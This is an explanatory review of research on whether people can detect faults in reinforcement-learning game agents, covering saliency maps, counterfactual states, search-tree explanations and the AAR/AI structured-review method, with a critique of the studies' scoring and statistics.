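# Can people find faults in a reinforcement-learning agent by watching it and reading its explanations?

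## What a fault in a learned agent is and how fault-finding is measured

A reinforcement-learning (RL) agent is a program that has learned by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. Its programmers decide what to reward, such as scoring points in a video game, and let the program play, often for millions of moves, while a learning algorithm makes it more likely to choose actions that led to rewards. Nobody writes the rules it follows. They are encoded in the numerical weights of a neural network, where even the engineers who trained it cannot read them. To find out whether the agent has learned something wrong, a person can watch it act or study an explanation of its decisions, usually a picture or diagram that other software computes from the agent.

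Since 2018, a small number of research groups have tested how well people can find faults in learned agents. Typically they took a small network that plays a computer game, made sure it had a known defect, and asked volunteers to find the defect. Success rates vary greatly between studies, partly because the volunteers were given different tasks. Picking the worse of two agents is much easier than pointing to the step at which an agent's reasoning goes wrong.

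### Agents that react and agents that plan

In the game Space Invaders, the situation, or state, is the picture on the screen, the actions are moves such as left, right and shoot, and the reward is the score. Olson, Khanna and colleagues describe the learning problem in its standard mathematical form, a Markov decision process, in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability T(s′, s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. With γ at 0.99, the value they used, a point earned a hundred steps from now counts for a little over a third of a point.

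A policy is the rule an agent has learned for choosing actions in different situations. An action value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Some agents learn these values and take whichever action has the highest one.

Most of the agents in the experiments are reactive. Their network takes in a picture and outputs an action, with no step in between that looks like reasoning. A planning agent looks ahead before it acts. The main example in this literature plays Tug of War, a custom game that a laboratory at Oregon State University built on the StarCraft 2 engine. Two players each defend a base in the top lane and another in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds they buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march and fight without further orders. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all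 four bases survive 40 rounds, the owner of the weakest one loses.

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agent chooses a purchase. A ranking function scores the possible purchases and keeps the 20 most promising, along with 10 likely replies by the opponent. For each of the 200 pairs, the transition function predicts the state of the game half a minute later. The agent repeats this process from every predicted state with 5 purchases and 3 replies, which gives 3,000 positions a minute ahead, and the leaf evaluation function estimates who will win from each one. The agent then works backwards to the present, assuming that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the agent, and makes the purchase with the best estimated outcome. The search tree is the branching record of these states, purchases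 and estimates.

Both functions are neural networks that learned from play, so both can be wrong. The transition function only approximates the game's real rules, and a person who knows the game may notice where the two differ.

### Failures and faults

In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) had volunteers search the trees of a Tug of War agent for faults, using terms borrowed from software engineering. In that field, a failure is outwardly incorrect behaviour with respect to the requirements. A strategy game has no list of required moves, so Khanna and colleagues call a decision a failure if the reviewer can see it and finds it not good enough by their own standards. A fault, or bug, is the erroneous reasoning inside the agent that can cause failures. This definition draws on a taxonomy by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy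 of Dependable and Secure Computing*. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes the same idea as a chain in which activation turns a fault into an error, and the error propagates until it becomes a failure, so a fault that is never activated can stay in a system unnoticed.

Whether something counts as a failure in this sense depends partly on the reviewer's judgment. This is a problem when the agent plays better than the reviewer, because a move that looks poor may be one the reviewer has not understood. The faults that Khanna and colleagues chose avoid this problem because they contradict the rules of the game or the agent's own neighbouring predictions.

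An agent can make good moves for bad reasons. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Atari games, including Breakout, where a paddle bats a ball at a wall of bricks. Along the top of each frame they placed "hint pixels" that encoded the move a strong expert agent would most probably make. The agents, which were trained to imitate the expert rather than to earn reward, learned to copy the hints, so they could play well only while the hints were there. They scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell them apart from control agents by watching them play. The control agents had random values in those pixels and had to follow the ball.

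Lam's group, five of the system's developers and designers, reviewed 13 games that their agent had lost. They soon stopped examining the opening rounds, because a strong agent recovers from a bad early purchase and its estimates for all the options are nearly equal. Khanna and colleagues, however, count such a purchase as a failure whatever happens later in the game.

Some faults never show in the agent's play. Damage to a base is permanent in Tug of War, yet Lam and colleagues found a branch of the tree in which an almost dead base had regained health a round later. If the agent would have rejected that branch anyway, the mistake doesn't change its moves, and only someone who reads the tree can find it.

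### Five tasks

A reviewer may have to notice a bad decision, tell a flawed agent from a sound one, locate the fault, name its cause, or repair the agent. Khanna and colleagues define locating the fault as finding the part of the explanation that reveals the wrong reasoning. A person can manage one of these tasks and fail at the next, and can sometimes complete a later task without completing an earlier one.

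Noticing bad decisions is not enough to tell which agent is flawed, because sound agents also make poor moves, and the hint-copying agents made none that revealed their flaw. People can also pick out the flawed agent without knowing what is wrong with it. Olson and colleagues showed 30 volunteers videos of two Space Invaders agents, one of which had learned the game with its own ship masked out. From the video, 17 of the 30 correctly picked the flawed agent, but none could name the object it had no information about.

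Another of Lam's examples shows that a person can locate a fault without knowing its cause. In one branch, the agent predicted that it would lose a base, which ends the game, yet it continued the branch for another round and gave itself an above-zero chance of winning. Anyone who knows the rules can point to the box that is wrong, but the cause is less clear. Lam and colleagues attribute the fault to the leaf evaluation function, then add that the tree-building procedure might be at fault, since it should have stopped when the base was lost. Fixing the evaluation function would require more training, while fixing the tree-building procedure would require correcting ordinary program code.

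Localisation is also limited because a reviewer can only point to what the explanation displays. Khanna and colleagues displayed 5 of the 20 purchases at the root of the tree and chose a portion that contained every fault they meant to count. A reviewer outside the laboratory cannot assume that the displayed portion contains every relevant fault.

Repairing a fault is also different from identifying it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark, so far without results, in which an AI coding agent repairs a broken RL agent with the help of an explanation method. In one condition, the coding agent receives a plain description of the malfunction. Rachum and colleagues predict that even then the repair will sometimes fall short, because carrying out a fix can be harder than finding what to fix. The benchmark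 scores only how well the repaired agent performs, so a repair could also succeed without anyone identifying the cause, perhaps by retraining the agent on more varied games.

### Natural, exaggerated and injected faults

To count how many faults a reviewer finds, an experimenter has to know which ones are there. Natural faults arise on their own during training. Khanna and colleagues used scripts to search the agent's predictions for impossibilities, then checked the results by hand and kept ten. Some were so slight that people in the pilot sessions rarely found them, and the team enlarged these into exaggerated faults. For the base that regained health, for instance, they set the predicted health to 20 at one decision point and 100 at the next.

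Injected faults are ones the experimenter adds deliberately, like the hint pixels and the masked ship. Rachum and colleagues plan to train one agent with a discount factor of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.99. A reward three steps away then counts for less than 3 per cent of its full value, rather than 97 per cent, so the agent takes small treasures nearby over larger ones farther away.

The choice affects which of the five tasks can be scored in an experiment. An experimenter who injects a fault knows its cause and can check whether a reviewer named it correctly. With a natural fault, the experimenter knows that a prediction is impossible but often has to guess why the agent made it. When the Tug of War agent predicted a type of enemy soldier that the enemy had no building to produce, Lam and colleagues could only suppose that the agent had met too few of those soldiers in training. Injected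 faults may not resemble those that training produces, however.

### What reviewers get to see

Five kinds of explanation recur in the experiments. One is the saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affected a decision. Greydanus and colleagues compute one by blurring a small patch of the screen at a time and measuring how much the network's output changes. They measure the change as ½‖π(I) − π(I′)‖², where I is the original frame, I′ is the blurred frame and π is the network's raw scores for the actions.

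Reward decomposition splits the agent's expected reward into named types and shows each as a bar. In Tug of War, the types are the eight ways a game can end, so a reviewer can see whether a high chance of winning comes from the top lane or the bottom one.

A counterfactual state is a version of a situation, changed as little as possible, in which the agent would have acted differently. In an example from Olson and colleagues, a generative network redraws a Space Invaders screen with one enemy missing, and the agent moves right instead of moving left and firing.

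A policy summary is a short selection of clips meant to show how the agent behaves overall. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 method for making these summaries, picks the moments when the action values differ most, because the choice of action matters most then.

A planning agent's search tree can serve as an explanation, with each predicted state and each estimated outcome drawn as a node. A reviewer can check any node against the rules of the game without following the whole calculation.

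### Scores, and what guessing earns

The easiest way to evaluate an explanation is to ask people whether it helped. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that researchers learn only people's opinions this way. The study by Olson and colleagues supports their objection, since all 60 participants called their explanations useful, including the 30 whose type of explanation had not made them any better at picking the flawed agent.

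Gyevnar and Towers recommend testing whether people can predict the agent's next action, its goal or sub-goal, or what change in the situation would alter its choice. They also recommend recording the time taken, which they describe as easy to measure but very noisy. These measures are objective, but they assess fault-finding only indirectly, because someone could predict a faulty agent's every move without realising that anything was wrong with it.

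Recall and precision measure fault-finding more directly. Recall is the share of the faults present that a reviewer found, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that were real faults. Khanna and colleagues had to adapt both, since one report could cover two bugs and several reports could repeat the same one. They gave each bug two points, one for marking the right place in the explanation and one for describing what was wrong, with half a point for a partial description. Finding the same bug again earned no extra points. Recall is the points earned divided by twice the number of bugs, and precision is the same points divided by twice the number of reports.

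The paper's appendix gives an example with three invented reviewers and three bugs worth two points each. Alice submits three reports, one of which matches no bug. She earns both points for two of the bugs, so her recall is 4/6.

| Reviewer | Reports | Points out of 6 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 3 | 4 | 4/6, or 67% | 4/(2 × 3), or 67% |
| Bob | 2 | 1 | 1/6, or 17% | 1/(2 × 2), or 25% |
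| Cindy | 4 | 3 | 3/6, or 50% | 3/(2 × 4), or 38% |

Cindy's precision is lower because she reported one bug four times. One of her reports earned all three of her points. If she had sent only that one, the formula would have given her a precision of 150 per cent, so precision here is not quite an ordinary percentage. Recall is also ambiguous, because a reviewer could score 50 per cent by marking the place of every bug and describing none, or by dealing fully with half of them.

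Neither number is a false-alarm rate, the proportion of sound items that a reviewer objects to. To calculate that, an experimenter has to show reviewers material known to be free of faults and record whether they object to it. Khanna and colleagues asked only for problems, in parts of the tree where they knew there were bugs. They could count a miss when a volunteer passed over a bug, but they could not count correct judgments that nothing was wrong.

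Precision cannot replace the missing rate, because it depends on how common faults are. Suppose a reviewer flags half of all faulty nodes and a tenth of all sound ones. In a tree with ten of each, the reviewer finds five faults and raises one false alarm, a precision of 83 per cent. In a tree with ten faulty nodes and a thousand sound ones, the same reviewer finds five faults and raises a hundred false alarms, and precision falls below 5 per cent. The volunteers also knew that there was something to look for, which someone who reviews an agent before its release does not know. Khanna and colleagues told their volunteers beforehand that the agent would lose, and Olson and colleagues told theirs that one of the two agents had a malfunction.

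When people choose between two agents, guessing gives the right answer 50 per cent of the time on average. Greydanus and Olson both added a "can't tell" option, which lowers this baseline slightly. If one person in ten picks it and the rest guess, about 45 per cent will be right. Of the 30 people in Olson's first group, 17 chose correctly from the video, 10 chose wrongly and 3 could not tell. Twenty-seven people guessing would do at least that well about one time in eight, so this result alone is weak evidence that anyone saw a difference. A second group of 30 made the same choice from video. Together the two groups had 36 right and 19 wrong, and guessing would produce a result at least that good less than 2 per cent of the time. The video seems to have carried some information, but a group of 30 was too small to show it.

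Chance levels differ between tasks. Gyevnar and Towers warn that people may guess an agent's next action easily, and anyone who notices that an agent makes the same move most of the time will score well. Olson and colleagues asked 30 people which of four objects in the game the flawed agent was blind to. Random guessing should have produced seven or eight right answers, but there were none. Unless many of them left the question open, the volunteers had drawn a definite but mistaken conclusion from what they watched.

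## Telling a flawed agent from a sound one

Judging that something is wrong with an agent, without saying where or why, is the easiest of the five tasks. Three experiments between 2018 and 2022 tested whether explanations make people better at this or at the related task of noticing single bad decisions. In each, people did best with the explanation the researchers had developed. The gains were large, but all three teams planted the faults themselves, and each explanation made the effects of those faults visible.

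### What people notice by watching

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students clips of two Breakout agents, one of which copied its moves from hint pixels while the other, the control agent, had to follow the game. Asked which had the more robust strategy, 11 students picked the control agent, 15 picked the hint-copier and 5 could not tell. The two agents played almost identically in the clips, so the students had little basis for choosing. When asked what the hint-copier mainly used to make its decisions, 21 students named the ball. The agent actually relied mostly on the hints, though the ball is a sensible guess for anyone who plays Breakout well.

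Olson and colleagues had each volunteer play Space Invaders for five minutes and then watch a complete game by each agent. Even with this extra preparation, only 36 of the 60 identified the agent that could not see its own ship.

The score was low partly because the researchers chose a subtle fault, blindness to the ship. They had first tried blinding agents to other things. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half, and one that could not see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Removing the barriers from view had no effect because the agent learned where they were, and no agent learned to play well without seeing the enemies. The researchers trained the flawed agent until it scored almost as well as the sound one, which took 160 million game steps, and picked videos in which each agent cleared all the enemies.

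Both teams therefore tested faults that watching does not reveal. Most reviewers would probably have needed only the video to catch the agent that hid under the barriers. The experiments don't measure how many of the faults that arise in practice are that easy to see.

### Adding a picture of what the agent uses

Greydanus and colleagues then showed the students the same clips with saliency maps overlaid. This time 18 picked the control agent, 8 picked the hint-copier, and 5 still could not tell. Students who changed their minds generally wrote that the other agent had attended mainly to "the green dots". If the 26 who chose had been guessing, the chance of 18 or more being right would have been about 4 per cent, so the evidence is moderate. No comparison group watched the clips twice without the maps, but a second look at nearly identical play should not have helped much.

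After seeing the maps, 21 students said that the hint-copier relied on the hint pixels, but only 18 judged the control agent more robust. At least three students therefore saw what the hint-copier was using and still did not judge the control agent more robust. Viewers of a saliency map have to work out for themselves whether relying on the marked parts is a defect. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 46 claims that researchers had drawn from such maps, including some by Greydanus and colleagues, and doubted that the maps alone could support them.

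Olson and colleagues instead used counterfactual states, which they generated with several neural networks trained on recordings of play by an agent that had finished training. An encoder compresses a game frame into a code of 16 numbers, and a discriminator learns to predict from that code which actions the agent favoured in that frame. The encoder learns to make those predictions fail, so the code ends up keeping only the parts of the picture that have no bearing on the agent's choice. A generator learns to redraw the frame from the code and the agent's action probabilities. Because the code lacks whatever drove the decision, the generator has to fill in those parts from the probabilities. Given different probabilities, it redraws those parts and leaves the rest alone.

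The probabilities have to be ones the agent might really produce. To find them, the program takes the agent's internal representation of the frame, A(s), and maps it into a smoother space in which nearby points stand for similar situations. It then searches that space for the point z that minimises

‖z − E_w(A(s))‖² + log(1 − π(D_w(z), a′))

where E_w and D_w are the mappings into and out of the smoother space, a′ is the alternative action, and π is the probability that the agent takes it. The first term keeps the new point close to the original situation, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely.

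An agent that can't see its ship can't base decisions on the ship's position. The ship should therefore stay in the same place in every picture while other objects appear and disappear. It never moved in the pictures of the flawed agent that the volunteers saw.

Every volunteer judged both agents, first from video and then with explanations, but saw only one kind of explanation. Thirty people saw counterfactual states. The other thirty saw a simpler baseline, the nearest neighbour. To find it, the program searched 25 million stored frames for ones in which the agent had taken a different action, and chose the frame most similar to the current one according to the agent's own internal representation.

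Each person studied 20 screenshots, ten from each agent, in random order and without knowing which agent was which. They saw each original frame beside the changed one and a copy with the differences highlighted. They spent at least 30 seconds on each set of three images and ticked the objects they thought the agent paid attention to. The program then added up their ticks for each agent, showed them the totals in a chart, and asked again which agent was malfunctioning and what it could not see.

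| Explanation | Picked the flawed agent from video | Picked it after the explanations | Named the ship after the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual states | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Nearest neighbours | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Rachum and colleagues cite this result as a rise in "flaw identification" from 57 to 90 per cent. The figures match the original, but they are the share of people who picked the right agent. The share who could say what was wrong with the flawed agent rose from 0 to 60 per cent.

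The paper reports two very different significance levels for the rise from 17 to 27, and its test treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different people. Even without that test, the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. In the least favourable case, 13 people switched to the right answer and 3 switched away from it, and random switching would produce a split at least that good about once in a hundred times.

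The nearest-neighbour pictures seem to have confused people. In the paper's table, right answers fell by five and "can't tell" answers rose by five, a change small enough to be chance. This contradicts the claim in one passage of the paper that the pictures significantly improved identification. Five people named the ship, but if everyone had guessed both the agent and the object, at least five would have been right about one time in three.

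The most useful comparison is between the two groups at the end, when one had 27 right and the other had 14. Both groups had watched the videos, taken a tutorial, studied the same 20 original frames and seen a chart of their own answers, so none of these can explain the difference. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in a thousand times.

Realism does not explain this result either, because the nearest neighbours were real frames from the game, while 30 other volunteers rated the generated pictures an average of 4 out of 6 for realism, against almost 5 for real frames. But the nearest stored frame often showed a very different moment, sometimes with extra aliens or from a new game, and often with the ship in another place. For the flawed agent, a picture in which the ship has moved is misleading evidence about the fault.

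The researchers gave their own method some help by raising a setting that controls how much the generated pictures change. They set it to 100 for the flawed agent, instead of the 50 they used for most agents, so that the changes would be easy to see. A reviewer who doesn't know which agent is flawed could not tune the pictures this way.

### Why an object that never changes was enough

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested whether pictures made by Olson's method show situations in which the agent would act differently. They fed the pictures back to the same two Space Invaders agents. The sound agent took the intended action in 18 per cent of cases and the flawed one in 17 per cent. The test may have been harsh, because it repeated a single frame four times, whereas the agents normally receive four successive frames, which show movement. But their new method, which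 trains the generator directly to make pictures that produce the intended action, reached 70 per cent for the sound agent and 53 per cent for the flawed one on the same test.

So most of the pictures that helped Olson's volunteers were probably not true counterfactuals. Huber and colleagues, who include Olson, explain that the pictures didn't need to be, because people can find an agent with a blind spot by seeing that one object never changes in the pictures while the others often do. The volunteers' reports fit this account. When reporting which part of the display they had used for each screenshot, the counterfactual group most often answered "mostly highlights", which show only where something changed.

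Huber and colleagues then set a harder task in which no agent was broken. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One used the game's normal scoring, which gives the most points for eating blue ghosts, another was rewarded for eating power pills, and the third for staying alive. They recruited people online and kept the results of 81. For each agent, participants named the objects that mattered most to its strategy. They averaged 0.8 out of 3 points with no explanation, 1.18 with Olson's pictures and 1.65 with the new ones.

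The same people then chose which agent should play for them if they wanted a high score or a long game. Neither kind of explanation improved these choices. Huber and colleagues suggest that people also needed to know Pacman well enough to judge which strategy suits each goal. For instance, a more aggressive agent can score higher by eating blue ghosts, but many people assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most.

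### Picking out single bad decisions

A reviewer can also go through an agent's decisions one by one. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, tested this with seven people who develop RL systems: four engineers, two graduate students and a professor. The agents drove cars in a simulated town or controlled a small team of soldiers in StarCraft 2. In each task, the researchers picked ten time steps, replaced the agent's choices with different ones, and asked the developers to report any abnormal behaviour.

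The developers used LangXRL, a system that explains each decision in a sentence. It detects the objects in the agent's view, blanks out one at a time, and measures the effect as

I = D_JS[π(·|τ) ‖ π(·|τ⁻ⁱ)]

where τ is what the agent has observed so far, τ⁻ⁱ is the same record with object i blanked out, π gives the agent's action probabilities, and D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. LangXRL links these influences across time steps and puts the strongest one into a template. A car might report that it observed a pedestrian moving to the right, so it braked to avoid the pedestrian. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see how its behaviour changes.

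In the driving task, the developers caught 61 of the 70 overrides, or 87.1 per cent. With the baseline, a 2018 method that learns to write explanations from human observers' examples, they caught 66.2 per cent. No whole number out of 70 gives 66.2 per cent, so the baseline figure either uses a different total or contains an error. Wu and colleagues report similar results for StarCraft.

The developers made 94 reports with LangXRL, 33 of which did not match an override. Other RL practitioners judged 27 of those 33 to be real abnormalities that the agents had produced without tampering, which leaves six false reports. The paper gives a false-report rate of 18.2 per cent, against 30.7 per cent for the baseline, but it calculates the 18.2 per cent from the 33 unmatched reports. Six false reports are about 6 per cent of all 94. The 27 real abnormalities suggest that the developers could notice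 natural failures as well as planted ones, though nobody knows how many natural failures they missed.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the explanations. Every developer used both systems, and Wu and colleagues do not report varying the order. If the baseline came first, as it does in their description, practice may have improved the developers' results with LangXRL. The baseline was also plain text, while LangXRL had replays, highlights and editing tools. No one reviewed the decisions by watching alone, so the experiment can't show whether either system's explanations were better than none. Experienced developers may not need an explanation to notice a fault such as a car accelerating towards a pedestrian.

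An override is also an unusual failure because the agent's policy is not at fault. LangXRL derives its explanation from the agent's own action probabilities, which the override does not change, then shows it beside an action the agent did not choose, so the two often clash. One developer gave an example from StarCraft, where agents with low health tend to hide. If LangXRL highlighted low health and the action was to attack, the developer said, something had gone wrong. When the agent itself makes a bad decision, the explanation and the action come from the same policy, so they may not clash at all.

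### Why these faults were findable

In all three experiments, the reviewer could see the effect of the tampering in the explanation itself. The saliency map highlighted the hint pixels, the generated pictures left the ship where it was, and LangXRL's sentences gave reasons that did not match the substituted actions. Results are less encouraging when the explanation contains no such sign. In the user study for *ACTER* (2024), people learned from explained examples of highway crashes and then tried to identify the action that caused new ones. Those who had seen counterfactual explanations succeeded 42.59 per cent of the time, compared with 42.22 per cent for those who had seen explanations without alternatives.

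The reviewers also had reason to expect a fault. Olson's volunteers knew that the malfunction was in the agent's sensors, and Wu's developers knew that their job was to report abnormal behaviour. The students in the Breakout study had to compare the robustness of two agents, a task that at least suggests the agents differ.

The faults were also large. One agent would have failed without its hints, and another could not locate its own ship. In the driving task, the agents' success rate rose from 20.6 to 62.3 per cent after Wu and colleagues changed the decisions that the developers reported. None of these experiments varied the size of the fault. Researchers can vary it by using mutant agents, which are copies of a trained agent with different amounts of noise added to their weights.

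The researchers had good reasons to control their experiments so tightly. Greydanus and colleagues planted the hint pixels partly to test the saliency maps, since they knew those pixels were decisive and a map that failed to mark them would be wrong. Olson and colleagues matched the agents' scores so that nobody could identify the flawed agent by its score. Olson's team considered asking people to predict the agents' moves instead, but Anderson and colleagues had found in 2020 that people given explanations sometimes predicted worse than random guessing, because agents can succeed in ways that make little sense to a human player.

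Rachum and colleagues argue that explanation methods must also be compared under controlled conditions. If each method is tested on a different fault, a better score may only mean that the fault was easier, so their planned benchmark tests every method on the same set of faults. They note that earlier studies, including one by Olson and colleagues, never compared methods on such a set. That study compared two methods, but on a single fault. Unlike the override test, the benchmark also includes a condition with no explanation method.

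Some of the planned faults would be harder to display than a missing ship. One agent, controlling a data centre's cooling, will have a temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. Another will train on summer weather and then have to work in winter, with no error in its code.

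## Locating faults in an agent's reasoning with a structured review

After deciding that an agent is flawed, a person still has to find where its reasoning goes wrong. With a planning agent, this means searching a tree of predictions for the ones that can't be right. Khanna and colleagues ran the main experiment on this task, with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. Everyone saw the same explanation of the same agent, and about half also worked through a fixed sequence of questions called After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI). For finding faults, this group earned nearly three times as much credit as the others, but still less than a quarter of the credit available.

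### From army debriefings to AI agents

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training exercises. A leader restates the objectives of the exercise, asks open questions about what happened, and gets the group to agree on an account of it. The group then discusses what went badly and plans what to do differently next time. Fire crews, hospitals and transport services later took up the method. Sawyer and Deering, who adapted it for medical training, divided it into seven steps, and the Oregon State laboratory behind Tug of War turned these into AAR/AI:

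1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game or other domain.
2. The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve.
3. The reviewer says what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the agent act and says what happened.
5. The reviewer says why it happened, with the agent's explanation to hand.
6. The reviewer draws a lesson from the decision, for example by saying what the agent should have done differently.
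7. After the last decision, the reviewer sums up what they have learned about the agent.

The reviewer repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. Khanna and colleagues argue that people given only an explanation have to both understand the agent and work out how to do so. AAR/AI is meant to spare them the second task.

The army's after-action review has a good record, but we can infer little from it about whether the version adapted for AI works. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) cites Keiser and Arthur's meta-analysis of 61 studies, which found a moderate benefit. Soldiers in an after-action review discuss their own performance and can do better next time, whereas AAR/AI is meant to help an outsider understand the agent, which learns nothing from the review.

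### Two studies without a comparison group

In *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020) first tried the process on 11 students who were familiar with strategy games but had taken no AI courses. The students watched a replay of a Tug of War game. After every third decision, a researcher stopped the replay and asked the questions, and the students thought aloud as they answered. At each stop they also got a paper diagram of part of the agent's search tree, starting from the four purchases it rated highest.

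Many of the students said the questions kept their thinking organised or logical. One said the process did not help, because experience with such games had already made the agent's behaviour clear. Some found the questions repetitive.

The researchers also rated the students' remarks on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-level scale that teachers use to classify learning, from recalling facts to forming new ideas. All 11 students reached the fifth level, evaluation, at least once, and ten reached the sixth. The fifth level requires a person to take a position and give reasons for it, but the position can be wrong. One student called a purchase "actually a really good decision", and the researchers did not test whether it was. Dodge and colleagues, who also report on these 11 students, concede that they can tell little or nothing from their data about how accurate the students' understanding was.

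Part of the apparent benefit may have come from the wording of the questions. The researchers sorted the students' remarks by the kind of information they contained, and each question prompted a different kind. When asked what should happen in the next three rounds, the students mostly talked about what could happen. About half of their remarks on what they would change concerned how to get a different result. Mai and colleagues count this variety as a strength of AAR/AI. Dodge and colleagues add that the wording of some questions almost dictated the kind of answer, so people may just have been answering what the researcher asked.

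Several students inferred a long-term plan from the tree and spoke about it confidently, although the agent looks only two decisions ahead. One felt certain that it was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base. This could hinder fault-finding, because a reviewer who believes the agent has a plan may excuse a bad move as part of it.

Dodge and colleagues then ran a second study, with 22 people and an interactive tree. One group could open the tree and read the states the agent predicted. The other saw only the current state and the possible purchases with their estimated values, which is all an agent without look-ahead could show. Both groups followed AAR/AI. The group with the full tree made 48 written statements that drew on the explanation, including 9 bug reports. The other group made 20, including 4 bug reports.

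The two versions also led to different kinds of reports. All four reports from people with the shorter version were questions about the agent's strategy, such as why it had bought nothing in round 36. Some people with the full tree found false predictions, such as a wrong number of marines, the cheapest soldiers in the game. People with the shorter version couldn't find these errors because it didn't show those predictions.

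These counts don't measure how well people found faults, because the researchers did not check the reports against a list of known bugs, and their category for bug reports also included remarks that the explanation was confusing. They describe the study as too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. Neither study had a group that reviewed the agent without AAR/AI, so neither could show whether the questions helped.

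### One explanation, two ways of reviewing it

Khanna and colleagues added the missing comparison group. They recruited people who had at least ten hours' experience of real-time strategy games and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They assigned 33 of them to AAR/AI and 32 to the comparison group by coin flip. The sessions lasted about two hours and took place over video calls during the Covid-19 pandemic, with up to seven people at a time.

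A researcher first spent 30 to 40 minutes teaching the participants the game and the software. The participants then had to find "problems" in the play of an agent they knew would lose. The team deliberately left "problem" undefined, telling participants, "If you think it's a problem, it's a problem."

The replay then paused at the agent's eighth and fifteenth decisions, which the team had chosen for the bugs they contained. At each one, everyone predicted what the agent would buy and in which lane, watched what it did, and described it. They then saw the search tree, which showed five of 20 purchases: the two the agent rated highest, the two lowest, and the one in the middle. For each purchase, the tree showed two rounds of predicted moves and states, followed by the agent's estimated chance of winning and the reward-decomposition bars for the four bases.

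Participants clicked on the parts of the tree that they thought were wrong. They had to spend at least 10 minutes on each decision and could spend up to 40. The two groups differed in what the software asked of them:

| Stage | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | Predict its purchase | Predict its purchase |
| After it acts | Say what it did, why, and what they would change | Say what it did |
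| Searching the tree | Finish one row before starting another, with no later changes | Move freely between rows |
| Reporting a problem | Mark the place, say how certain they are, answer what, why and what they would change, and add a label if they wish | Mark the place, rate the severity and describe the problem |

Each decision contained five bugs, nearly all of them exaggerated versions of natural faults. In one predicted state, the agent had 21 marines in a lane where its buildings could have produced only four. In another part of the tree, buying two marines instead of one cut the agent's estimated chance of winning from over 99 per cent to 0.1 per cent. To spot either bug, a person had to know the rules of the game and compare some numbers, but did not have to know how a neural network works.

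Each bug was worth two points, for a maximum score of 20. Two researchers independently scored the same fifth of the data and agreed on about 81 per cent of it, then divided the remaining data between them.

### What the reviewers found

The AAR/AI group did better on every measure:

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
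| Recall as points out of 20 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall is large, at 1.121 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than once in 10,000 times. The AAR/AI group also did better on each of the ten bugs. The evidence on precision is weaker, with a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations and a p-value of 0.046, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

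Both groups still missed most of the faults. The AAR/AI group earned less than a quarter of the available credit. The group without AAR/AI earned 8 per cent, even though its members knew the genre and had the agent's reasoning in front of them for up to 80 minutes. Khanna and colleagues do not report the points for location and description separately, so these averages don't show how often a reviewer found the right place but could not say what was wrong there.

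Most reports did not identify any of the ten bugs. In the AAR/AI group, the average report scored about 0.35 out of 2 points. If reports that matched a bug usually scored at least one point, about two in three reports scored nothing. Some of these repeated a bug that the same person had already reported, and some had a label indicating that the marked place was not a problem after all.

Participants could report any decision they disliked, but only the ten chosen bugs earned points, so a report that earned nothing could still be correct. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, most of the unmatched reports described real abnormalities. Khanna and colleagues don't mention checking unmatched reports, so their precision figures may be too low for both groups.

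Khanna and colleagues suggest that recall was low partly because participants ran short of time. A 40-minute tutorial and two 40-minute reviews would fill a two-hour session, leaving no time for a third review. However, participants in the AAR/AI group reported running out of time in only six labels. People in a hurry may not have stopped to write a label, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation. The researchers also think success rates would probably have been different if they had told participants what counted as a bug.

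### Why "almost six times as likely" is misleading

The paper's abstract says that AAR/AI participants were on average "almost six times as likely" to find any particular bug. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 5.889, and odds are not the same as likelihood in the ordinary sense. The odds of an event with probability p are

p / (1 − p)

so a bug that one person in ten finds has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. If the odds are 5.889 times higher, they come to 0.65, which corresponds to a probability of about 40 per cent. In this example, the second group is four times as likely to find the bug, even though its odds are almost six times as high. The two ratios are close only when both probabilities are small.

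Mean recall gives a simpler comparison: it was 0.233 in the AAR/AI group, about 2.9 times the other group's 0.080. Recall differs slightly from the share of people who found a bug because it includes partial credit, but it shows more directly how much of the available credit each group earned.

Bugs that almost nobody in the comparison group found can also inflate an average of odds ratios, because a small denominator makes a ratio very large. Khanna and colleagues could not calculate a ratio for one bug because nobody in the comparison group had found it.

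### What could have caused the improvement

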